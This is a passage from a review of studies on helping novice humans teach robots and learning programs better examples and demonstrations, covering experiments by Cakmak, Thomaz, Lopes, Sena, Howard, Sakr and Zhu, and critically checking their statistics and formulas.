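In the article's second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz tested whether people need the steps. They gave 40 new participants the heuristic version of the advice. Half taught angry face and half taught Humpty Dumpty, both with 16 features. They compared these groups with the corresponding groups from the first experiment.

People with the heuristic taught better than people with no guidance, both over the first few examples and at the end, but worse than people with the steps. On Humpty Dumpty, people with the heuristic spent slightly more time and asked slightly more questions than people with no guidance. So the advice improved the examples on the longer concept but did not make teaching quicker.

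Three quarters of the participants reported no problems. Some of the others complained about not knowing when to stop, and one was unsure whether to keep switching between positive and negative examples. Cakmak and Thomaz had told participants to alternate as they liked because they worried that people would treat the two pieces of advice as steps to follow in order.

The 40 people took part in a follow-up, so workers weren't randomly assigned to the steps or the heuristic. This weakens the comparison, because differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap. But Cakmak and Thomaz had predicted this result.

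### Polar bears and pandas

The faces suit guidance unusually well because the concept is an exact rule and a theorem gives the best examples. The other two experiments used nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which Cakmak and Thomaz had only the borderline heuristic.

In the animal experiment, 40 people taught a robot to tell polar bears from other animals, using the pool of 50 pictures. Twenty received the heuristic. After five examples, the guided teachers' robots were close to perfect and significantly more accurate than the unguided teachers' robots (p = .046). By the end of teaching, the difference had disappeared because nearly all the robots in both groups were close to perfect. Guided teachers seemed to reach that point in less time and with fewer examples.

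This is modest evidence. The p-value is only just below .05, and it comes from one point on a learning curve. The final scores don't distinguish the groups, which Cakmak and Thomaz attribute to the size of the pool, since participants could show enough of the 50 pictures to cover everything. The test also measured accuracy on the same 50 pictures, including those the participant had already shown. A nearest-neighbour classifier will normally get those right, so the more pictures a participant showed, the less the test measured recognition of new ones.

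The pictures people chose are more informative than the scores. Unguided teachers concentrated on a few typical polar bears, while guided teachers spread their choices more evenly. For the other category, guided teachers more often picked animals standing in snow and seals against a blue sea, which also appears behind some of the bears. These are good choices for a robot that compares colours. The computational teacher that used the heuristic also picked animals in snow.

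But guided teachers also chose one picture of a panda more often. A panda is an obvious near-miss for a polar bear to a person, because both are bears, but it wasn't one for this robot because the colours in the picture were not especially close to those in the polar bear pictures. The participants had read that the robot analyses colour and evidently used that information when they chose the snow scenes, but they also kept using everything else they knew about animals.

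The panda shows why any instruction to find examples that are "easy to confuse" is hard to follow. The teacher has to judge what the robot would confuse, and can only partly set aside what a person would confuse. Here this did little harm, probably wasting one picture. It would do more harm with a robot that judged similarity less like a person does, or by something harder to describe than colour.

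### Drawing alphas

In the last experiment, 40 people taught a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha by drawing examples with a mouse. They had no pool of examples to pick from this time, so they had to invent their own near-misses. The guided half drew shapes that were almost alphas but had a flaw a human reader would notice, and 17 of these 20 people reported no problems doing so.

The program lined up two drawings in time and measured how far apart their points were, with no explicit representation of those details. Cakmak and Thomaz report that guided teaching still led to significantly higher final accuracy than unguided teaching, and took less time on average. Evidently, a teacher's idea of a near-miss can be useful even if it doesn't exactly match what counts as one under the program's measure.

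The test was better than the one for the animals because the drawings came from 20 other people, each of whom drew seven letters five times. But only one in seven of the 700 drawings is an alpha, so a program that always answered "not alpha" would score about 86 per cent if each drawing counted equally. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether guidance helped the program recognise alphas or mainly made it less likely to label any drawing an alpha. The borderline non-alphas could plausibly have had either effect.

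The 2014 article on this experiment emphasises that guided teachers came closer to the computational teachers, whereas Cakmak's thesis describes accuracy in both groups as low compared with the greedy algorithm's. Cakmak also sees room for better advice. The greedy algorithm had an unfair advantage, though, because it chose its examples from the drawings used in the test.

Some people think of borderline examples without help. When asked about their strategy, four of the 20 unguided teachers described everything the guidance recommends, compared with two of 20 in the animal experiment and two of 80 in the face experiment. One planned to start with clear alphas and clear non-alphas and then try close cases "to fill the gap". Guidance is less useful to teachers like this, although it might lead them to show the close cases earlier.

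### What the experiments didn't ask of people

All the guided teaching in these experiments involved simulated learners. Only the 24 people in the first experiment taught a physical robot, and they had no guidance. Each example takes longer to set up on a real robot, so needing a few less would save more time. But setting up exactly the right example would also be harder than clicking an icon, and Cakmak and Thomaz expected people to have more difficulty with the optimal strategy in more realistic tasks.

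The participants also taught concepts that the researchers had chosen and explained. Someone teaching their own concept might label some examples wrongly, which couldn't happen with the faces.

Cakmak and Thomaz paid the web participants 40 or 50 cents and replaced anyone who left the written questions blank or gave an incomprehensible answer. This is a reasonable way to screen out people who are clicking through for the money, but the questions weren't the same in every group. Unguided teachers had to describe their strategy, while guided teachers had to say whether the advice was easy to follow. The check may therefore have removed somewhat different kinds of people from each group, and the article doesn't report how many it removed.

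Each web session lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, including reading the instructions and answering the questions, and each person taught one concept once. In 2010 people taught two concepts, but they were given the strategy before the second, and a reminder stayed on the screen until they finished. Nobody in any of these experiments went on to teach the same concept again, or a different one, without the instructions. The results therefore can't show whether people had learned how to teach the robot or were only following directions.

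## Does guidance help people choose which situations to demonstrate to a robot?

To learn a movement, a robot needs demonstrations instead of labels, and the teacher has to decide where each demonstration should start. Suppose a robot arm has to lift plants out of a tray and drop them in a bin. The tray holds 100 plants in ten rows of ten. The teacher doesn't want to demonstrate all 100, so they show a few and hope the robot can generalise to the rest.

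A teacher who demonstrates three neighbouring plants in the top row goes wrong in two ways. The robot may still miss the plants at the bottom, which Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, call undemonstrated states. The term covers only places where the robot still fails. A plant that the teacher never touched doesn't count if the robot can pick it anyway. The second and third demonstrations are ambiguous demonstrations, meaning that they are so similar to the first that the robot learns little or nothing from them. ("Redundant" would be a clearer word, since nothing about them is hard to interpret.)

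### A rule for choosing routes

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied a learner that crosses a map square by square. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means that it infers from the teacher's routes what the teacher values. The reward for a square is a weighted sum of its features, such as the type of ground, and the learner has to find the weights $w$. If the teacher takes action $a$ where $b$ was also possible, the learner concludes that

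$$w^\top(\mu_a - \mu_b) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the amounts of each feature that lie ahead after actions $a$ and $b$. In words, the chosen route must be worth at least as much as the other one. Each comparison rules out some possible weights.

Suppose the penalty for crossing a dark square is ten times the penalty for crossing a light one, and the robot can either cross one dark square or go around it on light squares. If the detour is two squares long, a teacher who takes it shows only that the dark penalty is at least twice the light one. If the detour is nine squares long, taking it shows that the dark penalty is at least nine times the light one. Crossing the dark square to avoid an 11-square detour shows that the dark penalty is at most 11 times the light one. The best starting points are therefore those where two routes are almost equally good, just as the best examples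 of a threshold lie close to it on either side.

Cakmak and Lopes wrote a program that samples many possible sets of weights and greedily picks the demonstration that rules out the most of them. When they chose starting points at random instead, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on two tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

They then turned the principle into heuristic guidance, which was worded the same way for every task. Participants read that the most informative paths show the robot every type of terrain and which way to go when it has several viable options. They also read that a path is less informative "if the alternatives are obviously bad".

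Eighty people on Mechanical Turk each taught one of four tasks. Half received this advice, and the other half were told only to choose the most informative paths. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the best route from there, so people chose only the starting point and couldn't demonstrate a bad route. The last three columns of the table show the share of possible weights that still fitted the demonstrations, so lower is better.

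| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, advice | Weights left, no advice | Weights left, advice | Weights left, optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a star; both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Reach a star; dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Reach either of two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
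| Reach either treasure; one is worth twice as much | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Each task had only ten people per group, so the results for individual tasks are weak evidence. Cakmak and Lopes write that the reduction in the remaining weights was significant only for the equal treasures, but their table gives p = .07 for that task and p < .05 only for the costly terrain. The pooled counts are stronger evidence, as 17 of the 40 guided teachers were optimal, compared with 5 of the 40 others (Fisher's exact test, p = .005).

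Most guided teachers still missed the best starting points. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, some started right next to the goal, and some tried to involve obstacles. Others gave too few demonstrations. In the costly-terrain task, three more people came close by starting in a corner from which the path led through the important junction, so their demonstrations were still fairly informative.

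The advice accurately describes a good starting point, but the teacher still has to find one, which is the hard part. To find a place where two routes are almost equally good, a person has to estimate the length of both, counting one kind of ground ten times as much as the other. The program had already drawn the best route from each square, but not the alternative.

### What the teacher believes about the robot

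The advice about routes also doesn't depend on what the robot has learned so far. Sena and Howard, at King's College London, centred their approach on the robot's progress. Their model separates what the robot can do from what the teacher thinks it can do. The teacher can't observe the robot's ability directly, so they estimate it from the attempts they have watched and their prior expectations of robots. The teacher then chooses the next demonstration to fill the gaps they think remain.

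In this model, a teacher who overestimates what the robot can do stops too early and leaves some states undemonstrated, while one who underestimates it keeps giving ambiguous demonstrations. Sena and Howard therefore tried to correct teachers' estimates, mainly by showing them what the robot could do.

They score teaching with two measures. Let $B$ be the set of situations that the robot should handle, $R$ the set that it can handle now, and $b$ the set of demonstrations. Teaching efficacy $\varepsilon$ is the share of the task that the robot has learned, and teaching efficiency $\eta$ is that share divided by the number of demonstrations:

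$$\varepsilon = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{|b|}$$

If the robot can pick 90 of the 100 plants after six demonstrations, efficacy is 90 per cent and efficiency is 15 per cent. Efficiency would reach 100 per cent only if one demonstration taught the whole task.

Under this definition, a teacher can score well by stopping too soon. Someone who gives one demonstration and leaves the robot able to pick only 20 plants has an efficiency of 20 per cent, which is higher than that of the teacher in the previous example. Efficiency is therefore informative only when considered together with efficacy.

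### Showing people where the robot succeeds

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a small robot arm to get through a flat maze. They gripped the end of the arm and guided it from a 20 cm by 6 cm start zone, past two obstacles, to a goal. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in the start zone, which the researchers approximated with a grid of 140 points.

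The learner was a task-parameterised Gaussian mixture model. It describes the demonstrated movements relative to several reference points (here the start, goal and obstacles) and blends these descriptions into a path from a new starting point. It generalises well from a few demonstrations, but it can't improve on them by practising.

Each person taught the task under three conditions:

- With no feedback, they gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed.
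- With visual feedback, they saw a picture of the maze after each demonstration, with the robot's predicted path from every grid point. Successful paths were green and failed ones red.
- With visual feedback and rules, they saw the same picture and followed instructions about where to start next.

The rules were to give the first demonstration anywhere in the zone, then give more within 4 cm of it until green paths surrounded it. After that, people were to start new demonstrations within 4 cm of successful points, on the side with the most red. This was meant to prevent gaps and repeated demonstrations.

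Median efficiency was 7.6 per cent without feedback, 13.4 per cent with the picture and 14 per cent with the picture and the rules. Both kinds of help were significantly better than no feedback (p = .006 and p = .017). They did not differ significantly from each other (p = .80), although scores varied less among people who had the rules.

Efficiency rose from 7.6 to 13.4 per cent, an increase of about 76 per cent. Sena and Howard describe this as an improvement of about 180 per cent, but 13.4 is about 176 per cent *of* 7.6, not 176 per cent more. An earlier conference paper, *Teaching Human Teachers to Teach Robot Learners* (Sena, Zhao and Howard, 2018), gives the same 180 per cent figure, with the same number of participants and the same test statistic. The two papers evidently report the same experiment, so neither replicates the other.

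Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 did reasonably well. With the picture, the efficiency score rose and everyone's robot came close to mastering the whole start zone. An efficiency of 13.4 per cent corresponds to covering 90 per cent of the zone in about seven demonstrations.

Some of the gain may have come from practice, however. Everyone taught the same maze three times, apparently in the order listed above, so people had already taught it once before they saw the picture. Practice would also make it harder to compare the picture alone with the picture plus rules. The experiment can't show whether the rules work on their own, because nobody received them without the picture. The rules would be very hard to follow without the picture, since they refer to the red and green paths.

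### Showing people a few attempts

A picture of every possible path is practical for a flat maze but less practical for a robot with many joints. In the second experiment, Sena and Howard used the plant tray and let people watch the robot itself. Each attempt took about 25 seconds. Testing all 100 plants after each demonstration would have taken more than 40 minutes, so someone had to choose which attempts to show.

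The participants were 36 people from a plant nursery who knew the job but had no background in robotics. Each taught the robot in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Sena and Howard divided them into four groups of nine. The first group didn't see the robot try the task until the end of the session. The second saw the robot repeat the demonstration they had just given. The third could ask the robot to try any plant at any time. The fourth watched the robot try the four corner plants and one in the centre of the tray after every demonstration.

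| What the teacher saw | Mean efficiency | Plants still missed per session | Ambiguous demonstrations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 12.8% | 18 | 54 |
| A replay of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 23 | 51 |
| Attempts they chose themselves | 15.3% | 18 | 39 |
| The corners and the centre | 23.5% | 31 | 6 |

(The third column divides Sena and Howard's totals of undemonstrated states by the 27 sessions in each group. They don't state that the totals cover all the sessions, but the efficiency scores would be impossible otherwise.)

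The group that watched the corners and the centre was significantly more efficient than each of the others. Sena and Howard report an improvement of about 169 per cent, but this figure is again a ratio. On average, the group was 1.69 times as efficient as the others, a gain of 69 per cent. Its efficiency was 10.8 percentage points higher than with no feedback.

But the corner group's robots missed the most plants, about 31 out of 100, compared with 18 for the no-feedback group, who saw nothing until the end. Dividing efficacy by efficiency suggests that the corner group gave roughly three demonstrations per session and the no-feedback group roughly six. Later demonstrations usually add less than earlier ones, so stopping at three would raise the efficiency score even if the demonstrations were no better.

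The procedure also left the corner group less time to teach. Five attempts take about two minutes, so the group could give only six or seven demonstrations in 15 minutes. Sena and Howard mention this as one possible reason for the missed plants. Another is that people wrongly decided the robot had enough demonstrations.

The corner group gave very few ambiguous demonstrations, which suggests that they also chose better. That evidence is also confounded, because Sena and Howard classed demonstrations as ambiguous when they changed efficacy very little, and a teacher who continues longer will give more of those. Comparing efficacy after the same number of demonstrations would separate the effect of better choices from that of stopping earlier. Cakmak and Thomaz made that kind of comparison for the cartoon faces.

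A replay shows only that the robot can repeat what it has just seen. It may help people notice slips, since the group that saw replays never demonstrated the wrong plant while each of the others did so three or four times, but it didn't show them what the robot could do in other situations. People who chose the robot's attempts themselves did little better, which suggests that novices don't know how to test whether a robot can generalise.

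Sena and Howard found no overall improvement across the three sessions, but the corner group did pull ahead. In the first session, it was not significantly more efficient than the groups that watched replays or chose their own attempts. By the third, its efficiency was 27 per cent, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the other groups. These people may have been learning where to demonstrate, or that they could stop sooner. They had the feedback in all three sessions, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without it.

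### A display that picks the next demonstration

In both experiments, the teacher still had to decide what to do about the robot's failures. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a computer suggest where to start the next demonstration and displayed the suggestion through a HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view.

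The computer tests the learned model from every point in the start zone and gives each point a score $p$:

$$p = w_1 d_{\text{goal}} + w_2 n_{\text{collision}} + w_3 n_{\text{outside}}$$

The three terms measure how far from the goal the path ends, how much of it runs into obstacles and how much of it leaves the workspace. The computer then calculates an entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, and suggests the point where it is highest. Entropy normally measures uncertainty, but here it depends on how badly the robot performs in the test, so it is closer to a measure of failure than of the learner's uncertainty.

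The formula is also odd for that purpose. The quantity $-p\log p$ rises until $p$ is about 0.37, then falls back to zero at $p = 1$. Taken literally, the formula would make a starting point where the robot fails as badly as possible look as settled as one where it succeeds perfectly. Sakr and colleagues set the weights by experiment, and those weights may keep the scores low enough to avoid this problem.

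They first compared their method with Sena and Howard's rules in simulation, on a larger version of the maze. A script followed each method exactly, starting once from each of 56 points. The entropy method was 210 per cent more efficient, according to their abstract. In 61 per cent of the trials, the script following the rules reached a dead end because it had already demonstrated every nearby point and the robot still performed poorly.

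This is a weakness in the rules, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. Sena and Howard chose the 4 cm step for a start zone less than a fifth the size of this one, and Sakr and colleagues describe the rules with the same step. Sena and Howard also designed the rules for people, who might abandon an instruction that had stopped working.

### What people did when the display was gone

Sakr and colleagues then ran a user study that included teaching without the display. Twenty-four people taught a Kuka industrial arm to get through the maze, steering it with a joystick. They began with no guidance and gave demonstrations until they thought they had given enough. Then they saw which starting points the robot had mastered.

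Participants then completed three rounds of training with the headset. Half saw a heat map of the entropy across the start zone, and the other half saw only the point with the highest entropy. They gave a demonstration at that point, the display updated, and they repeated this until the robot could succeed from 90 per cent of the zone. They then taught the same maze again without the display, to test retention, and finally a reversed version with one starting point and a zone of possible goals, to test transfer.

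In the first round, the median number of demonstrations was six in the heat-map group and seven in the single-point group. In both later tests, the median was four in both groups, and the robot mastered about the same share of the zone as before. The demonstrations also moved from the middle of the zone to the corners. For retention, the results were about 1,387 times as likely if efficiency had changed after training as if it had not (this ratio is the Bayes factor).

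The size of the reported improvement is harder to interpret. Sakr and colleagues report that efficiency on the retention test improved by 140 per cent in the heat-map group and 164 per cent in the single-point group, and on the transfer test by 146 and 198 per cent. The abstract of the 2025 journal version repeats the 198 per cent figure. But if efficacy stays the same, cutting the number of demonstrations from six to four raises efficiency by 50 per cent, and cutting it from seven to four raises it by 75 per cent.

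The retention figures therefore make more sense as ratios, which would mean gains of about 40 and 64 per cent. We can't confirm this from the medians, because the percentages presumably come from averages. But the manuscript also uses percentages loosely elsewhere. It reports that efficiency under Sena and Howard's rules fell by 200 per cent when human demonstrations replaced computer-planned ones, although a quantity that can't be negative can't fall by more than 100 per cent.

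The transfer result also needs a correction for task size. Sakr and colleagues compared efficiency on the reversed maze, which had 32 possible goals, with the baseline on the original maze, which had 56 possible starts. Teachers had a smaller zone to cover in the reversed maze, which could explain why they appeared to improve more on the new task than on the one they had practised.

The study also had no group that taught the maze several times without the entropy display. Everyone saw the results of their first attempt, and a person who had used seven demonstrations might have tried fewer the next time even without it. The study shows that people taught more efficiently after training, but it can't separate the effect of the display from the effects of practice and ordinary feedback.

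The interviews suggest what people had learned. Before training, 19 of the 24 already planned to cover the zone with a grid of points. Afterwards, one said that a large number of points was unnecessary "as long as I pick the four corners of the rectangular area". Almost everyone gave about as many demonstrations in the retention test as they had averaged in training. People seem to have remembered where to demonstrate and how many demonstrations to give, and both worked on the reversed maze because its goal zone was also a rectangle.

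Some people taught better after training but didn't believe they had. Eight of the 24 rated their own performance lower than before. One of them had gone from 16 demonstrations to four and wasn't sure that four had covered enough of the zone. A teacher with this doubt might go back to 16 as soon as a mistake had serious consequences.

Choosing the right places also can't make up for clumsy movements, and guiding people to make each movement accurately is a separate problem. Sakr and colleagues describe one person who taught the robot the whole zone with three smooth demonstrations, and another who gave six poor ones and taught it only 43 per cent of the zone.

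### A rule in the head or a display on the task

None of these studies compared giving people a rule to remember with giving them a display for the same task. Sena and Howard's participants got the rules only together with the picture, and Sakr and colleagues compared the rules with the entropy method without human participants. The case for either approach therefore depends on what it requires the teacher and the designer to do.

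Cakmak and Lopes's advice takes a few sentences, and a teacher can apply it to a new map without any help from the robot. But the teacher has to recognise a good starting point, and more than half of the guided teachers didn't find the best ones. With a display, teachers don't have to do this themselves, but a designer must first list the situations to test and specify how the computer should detect success. Both steps were easy for the maze but would be harder for a household task that the robot's owner has just thought of.

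Newer displays still need a way to find where the robot fails. *Making Learner Weakness Actionable for Learning from Demonstration with Novice Teachers* introduces CLASP. After each round, CLASP shows the teacher a map with coloured circles marking the parts of the task they have covered and the parts where the robot still struggles. Success rates were up to 20 per cent better than with other methods for the same number of demonstrations. But CLASP also makes the robot train harder on its weak regions, so better choices by the teacher may account for only part of that gain.

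A display can also improve the demonstrations without teaching the person anything, because someone can start wherever the headset puts a dot without knowing why it is there. Sakr and colleagues expected the heat map to teach people more than the single dot, because it showed the robot's progress everywhere. The comparison was inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.4 and 0.6, and both groups ended up using the corners. Participants who saw only the dot had to find a pattern in its suggestions, which is easy on a rectangle. If the robot's weak points had been scattered irregularly, participants might have had nothing simple to remember once the dot was gone.

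## How is guidance computed for motor skills and rewards, and how much does it help while it is on?

The maze and plant-tray studies had to test the robot from many starting points to find out how good a set of demonstrations was. If the learner is simple enough, a computer can calculate this from a formula without running the robot. Matthew Howard's group at King's College London used this approach in three user studies of motor skills. The computer scored how varied the demonstrations were, drew the action the teacher should have shown, or displayed the reward they should have given, depending on the study.

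### Teaching as two nested optimisations

In these studies, a skill is a control policy. This is a rule that takes the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and returns an action, such as a force or a small movement. The rule has the form

$$u = \theta^\top \phi(x)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, $\phi(x)$ is a list of features computed from the state, and $\theta$ holds the weights on those features. A demonstration is one state paired with one action, so it is much shorter than guiding a robot through a maze.

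Suppose a robot slides along a rail and should come to rest at position 23. At each step it should cover a fifth of the remaining distance, so at position $r$ it should move $0.2(23 - r)$, or $4.6 - 0.2r$. The features are $r$ and the constant 1, and the weights to teach are −0.2 and 4.6.

Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, write the teacher's problem as

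$$\min_{D}\ \rho(\tilde\theta, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde\theta = A(D), \quad \varepsilon(D) \le \varepsilon_{max}$$

The teacher chooses the demonstrations $D$ in the outer optimisation, and the learner $A$ fits its weights $\tilde\theta$ to them in the inner one. The teaching risk $\rho$ is the distance between the learned and target weights, and the effort $\varepsilon$ is the number of demonstrations. The formula is the general one from the overview led by Xiaojin Zhu (Yuqing Zhu led the robot study), except that it caps the effort instead of trading it against the risk.

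The learner is ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

$$\tilde\theta = (\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top \mathbf{u}$$

Each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one demonstrated state, and $\mathbf{u}$ lists the actions the teacher gave. The solution shows how the learned weights depend on the teacher's choices, whereas a neural network would give no such formula.

### A score for how varied the demonstrations are

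Suppose someone teaches the rail robot with demonstrations at positions 10 and 11. The correct moves are 2.6 and 2.4, but the person makes the second move 2.5. The robot fits a line through the two points, gets $3.6 - 0.1r$, and stops at 36 instead of 23. If the person demonstrates at 10 and 20 and makes the same slip of 0.1 on the second move, the robot learns $4.5 - 0.19r$ and stops at 23.7. The first result is much worse because the two positions were too close together.

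The general version of this is easiest to see when regularisation is negligible and there are as many demonstrations as features, so that $\Phi$ is square. If $\mathbf{e}$ lists the teacher's errors in the actions, the errors in the learned weights are

$$\tilde\theta - \theta = \Phi^{-1}\mathbf{e} = \frac{\text{adj}(\Phi)\,\mathbf{e}}{\det\Phi}$$

The entries of the adjugate, $\text{adj}(\Phi)$, are sums of products of the features, so they stay moderate if the features do. The determinant can still be close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. The teacher should therefore choose states that make $|\det\Phi|$ as large as possible. On the rail, $|\det\Phi|$ is the distance between the two positions, which is 1 for the bad pair and 10 for the good one.

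Marina Aoyama and Howard turned this condition into a score for human teachers in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021):

$$s = 100\,|\det\Phi|$$

With two features, $|\det\Phi|$ is the area of the parallelogram between the two feature vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is $\omega$, the area is $\sin\omega$. Suppose the teacher's action errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error in the weights is then

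$$\sigma^2\,\text{tr}\left[(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\right] = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\sin^2\omega}$$

| Angle between the two demonstrations | Score | Expected squared error, compared with 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100 | 1 |
| 45° | 71 | 2 |
| 30° | 50 | 4 |
| 10° | 17 | 33 |

The score falls more slowly than the error rises. At a score of 71, the robot's expected error is already double the lowest it could be, though the teacher might think the score is quite good.

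With three or more features, two sets of demonstrations can have the same score but very different errors. For example, three feature vectors of length 1, two of them 10 degrees apart and the third perpendicular to both, have a score of 17 and an expected squared error of about $67\sigma^2$. Three vectors that are equally close to one another can also score 17, but with an error of about $20\sigma^2$. The score also depends on the length of the vectors, so it is not very informative unless the designer scales the features sensibly.

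The score is useful because a computer can calculate it from the states alone, without knowing what the person wants to teach. It would therefore work just as well for a skill the robot's owner had only just thought of. But the score doesn't depend on the actions, so someone could choose perfectly varied states, show the wrong action in every one, and still score 100.

### Guiding people with the score

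Aoyama and Howard used the score to guide and train novices who taught a torque-controlled pendulum. They report in the abstract that guidance and training led to an "up to 66.5% decrease in error" in the skill the robot learned. This figure is a best case and covers training as well as guidance, so it doesn't measure the average benefit of having the score on the screen.

The score can only help people choose more varied states. More variety reduces the damage done by inaccurate actions, but the actions may stay as inaccurate as before. They might even get worse, since a person may find it harder to judge the right torque for an unusual state than for a familiar one.

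### Separating the choice of states from the accuracy of actions

The 2024 study starts from the same learner but concentrates on the actions. Let $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ be the list of ideal actions, meaning those from which the learner would arrive at exactly the target weights. Both $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta$ then come from the same formula, with different actions put into it, and subtracting one from the other gives

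$$\tilde\theta - \theta = (\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top(\mathbf{u} - \bar{\mathbf{u}})$$

The size of a matrix times a vector is never more than the size of the matrix times the size of the vector, so

$$\rho \le \underbrace{\left\|(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top\right\|}_{\rho_1}\ \underbrace{\left\|\mathbf{u} - \bar{\mathbf{u}}\right\|}_{\rho_2}$$

The first factor, $\rho_1$, depends only on which states the teacher demonstrates, and the second, $\rho_2$, on how far their actions are from the ideal ones. A person can therefore be good at choosing examples but bad at labelling them accurately, or the reverse. Aoyama and Howard's score helps with $\rho_1$. Zhu and colleagues had the computer choose the states instead, and gave people feedback on $\rho_2$.

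Zhu and colleagues divided the labour this way partly because Sena and Howard had found that people struggle to choose situations that test whether a robot can generalise. They also thought a novice might be confused because many different sets of states are equally good for a ridge regression learner.

The bound describes the worst case, so a smaller action error doesn't always mean a better robot. With two perpendicular feature vectors of length 1 and negligible regularisation, a total action error of 0.1 produces a weight error of exactly 0.1. If the vectors are 10 degrees apart, the same total can produce a weight error between 0.07 and 0.81, depending on whether the two action errors go in the same direction. Feedback on the actions is therefore most reliable when the states are well chosen.

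The system added states pseudo-randomly and rejected any that would have made $\Phi$ ill-conditioned, meaning its determinant would be close to zero. This ruled out the worst sets, but the system didn't search for the best states, so the acceptable sets still varied. Some of the difference in error between episodes may therefore come from which states the computer picked.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

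Zhu and colleagues cap the number of demonstrations at the number of features, so a skill with five features gets five. They describe this as the minimum needed to span the feature space, citing Liu and Zhu (2015), *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*. But Liu and Zhu prove that a single example can teach a ridge learner any set of weights, however many features there are. If the model also has a constant term that the learner doesn't regularise, two examples are enough.

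Regularisation reduces the number of examples needed. When the data don't determine the weights in some direction, ridge regression uses the smallest value that fits. A teacher who knows this can choose an example whose features point in the same direction as the target weights, then make the label slightly too large to compensate for the shrinkage. Liu and Zhu's general lower bound on the number of examples is $d - \text{rank}(A) + 1$ when the regulariser affects the target, where $d$ is the number of weights and the matrix $A$ determines which weights the learner shrinks. Ridge regression shrinks all of them, so the bound is 1. Without regularisation, the bound is $d$, the number the King's group uses.

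The simulated arm in the 2024 study shows that an optimal teaching set can be strange. Its five features are the two coordinates of the arm's tip, the two components of the tip's velocity, and a constant. The correct horizontal force is $0.8 - r_1 - \dot r_1$ and the correct vertical force is $1.2 - r_2 - \dot r_2$, which together bring the tip to rest at (0.8, 1.2). Teaching this policy takes two demonstrations, because with only one, the learned weights for both forces would be multiples of the same feature vector. The teacher would place the tip at (−1.25, 0) with a velocity of (−1.25, 0), then at (0, −0.83) with a velocity of (0, −0.83), and in each demonstration make one force component slightly larger than the target policy requires.

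Finding these two states requires already knowing all the weights. Five varied states work for any target if the actions are right, so five is a sensible number for a system that has to choose the states in advance, although it isn't the teaching dimension of a ridge learner.

### Arrows that show the ideal action

Zhu and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, with 32 people teaching the simulated arm and another 32 teaching a small desktop robot arm. None had a professional background in robotics. In both experiments, the computer presented a state and the person chose an action. On the simulator, they drew an arrow for the force on the tip of the arm. Guided participants then saw a second arrow showing the ideal action, so they could compare direction and length. A progress bar showed how much of the demonstration budget they had used.

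The physical robot moved in a horizontal plane, where a screen displayed the arrows. The robot's actions were small movements instead of forces. Participants wore a seat belt, which kept their viewpoint consistent.

Each experiment had five phases:

- P1: everyone taught the first skill, reaching a point, without guidance.
- P2: everyone taught the second skill, reaching a line, without guidance.
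- P3: everyone taught the first skill eight more times. Only the guided group saw the ideal arrows.
- P4: everyone taught the first skill again without guidance.
- P5: everyone taught the second skill again without guidance.

Both groups also saw the robot carry out what it had learned. P4 and P5 tested retention and transfer, so the effect of the arrows while they were on is the change from P1 to the last episode of P3.

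| | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Features, and so demonstrations allowed per episode | 5 | 3 |
| Change in weight error, guided group | −2.03 ± 0.82 | −5.30 ± 1.79 |
| Change in weight error, control group | +0.03 ± 0.53 | −1.54 ± 3.44 |
| Reduction in the guided group's mean error | 69.40% | 88.26% |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, the guided and control groups differ by about three standard deviations in the simulation and 1.4 on the physical arm. Both differences are large, and either would be very unlikely to arise by chance with this many people.

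The abstract reports an average improvement of 78.83 per cent, which is the mean of 69.40 and 88.26. The introduction's figure of 78.04 is apparently a slip. The 78.83 figure therefore describes how people taught in the eighth guided episode, when the ideal arrow still appeared after each demonstration. In the simulation, the improvement was smaller once the arrows were gone.

People couldn't trace the ideal arrow, because it appeared only after they had drawn their own, but they may have been able to remember it. Zhu and colleagues write that the states differed between phases, which leaves open whether the eight episodes of P3 all used the same states. If they did, a person could have repeated a remembered correction in the next episode without understanding the skill any better.

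### What the arrows corrected

Before training, people in both groups tended to draw long arrows that pointed at the target. This is a natural way to say "go there", but the robot treats the arrow's length as part of the instruction. If the tip of the simulated arm is at (0.3, 0.2) and moving towards the target with a velocity of (0.5, 1.0), the formulas above give an ideal force of zero, because the arm already has all the speed it should have. A person asked to show the arm what to do would probably still push it.

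Most people in the control group experimented with the direction of their arrows but never corrected the length, while the guided group began to consider both. This makes sense because people couldn't easily work out the correct length themselves. In the physical experiment, the arm was supposed to move a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. A third would have been just as correct a way to reach a point, so the guidance defined part of the skill as well as helping people teach it.

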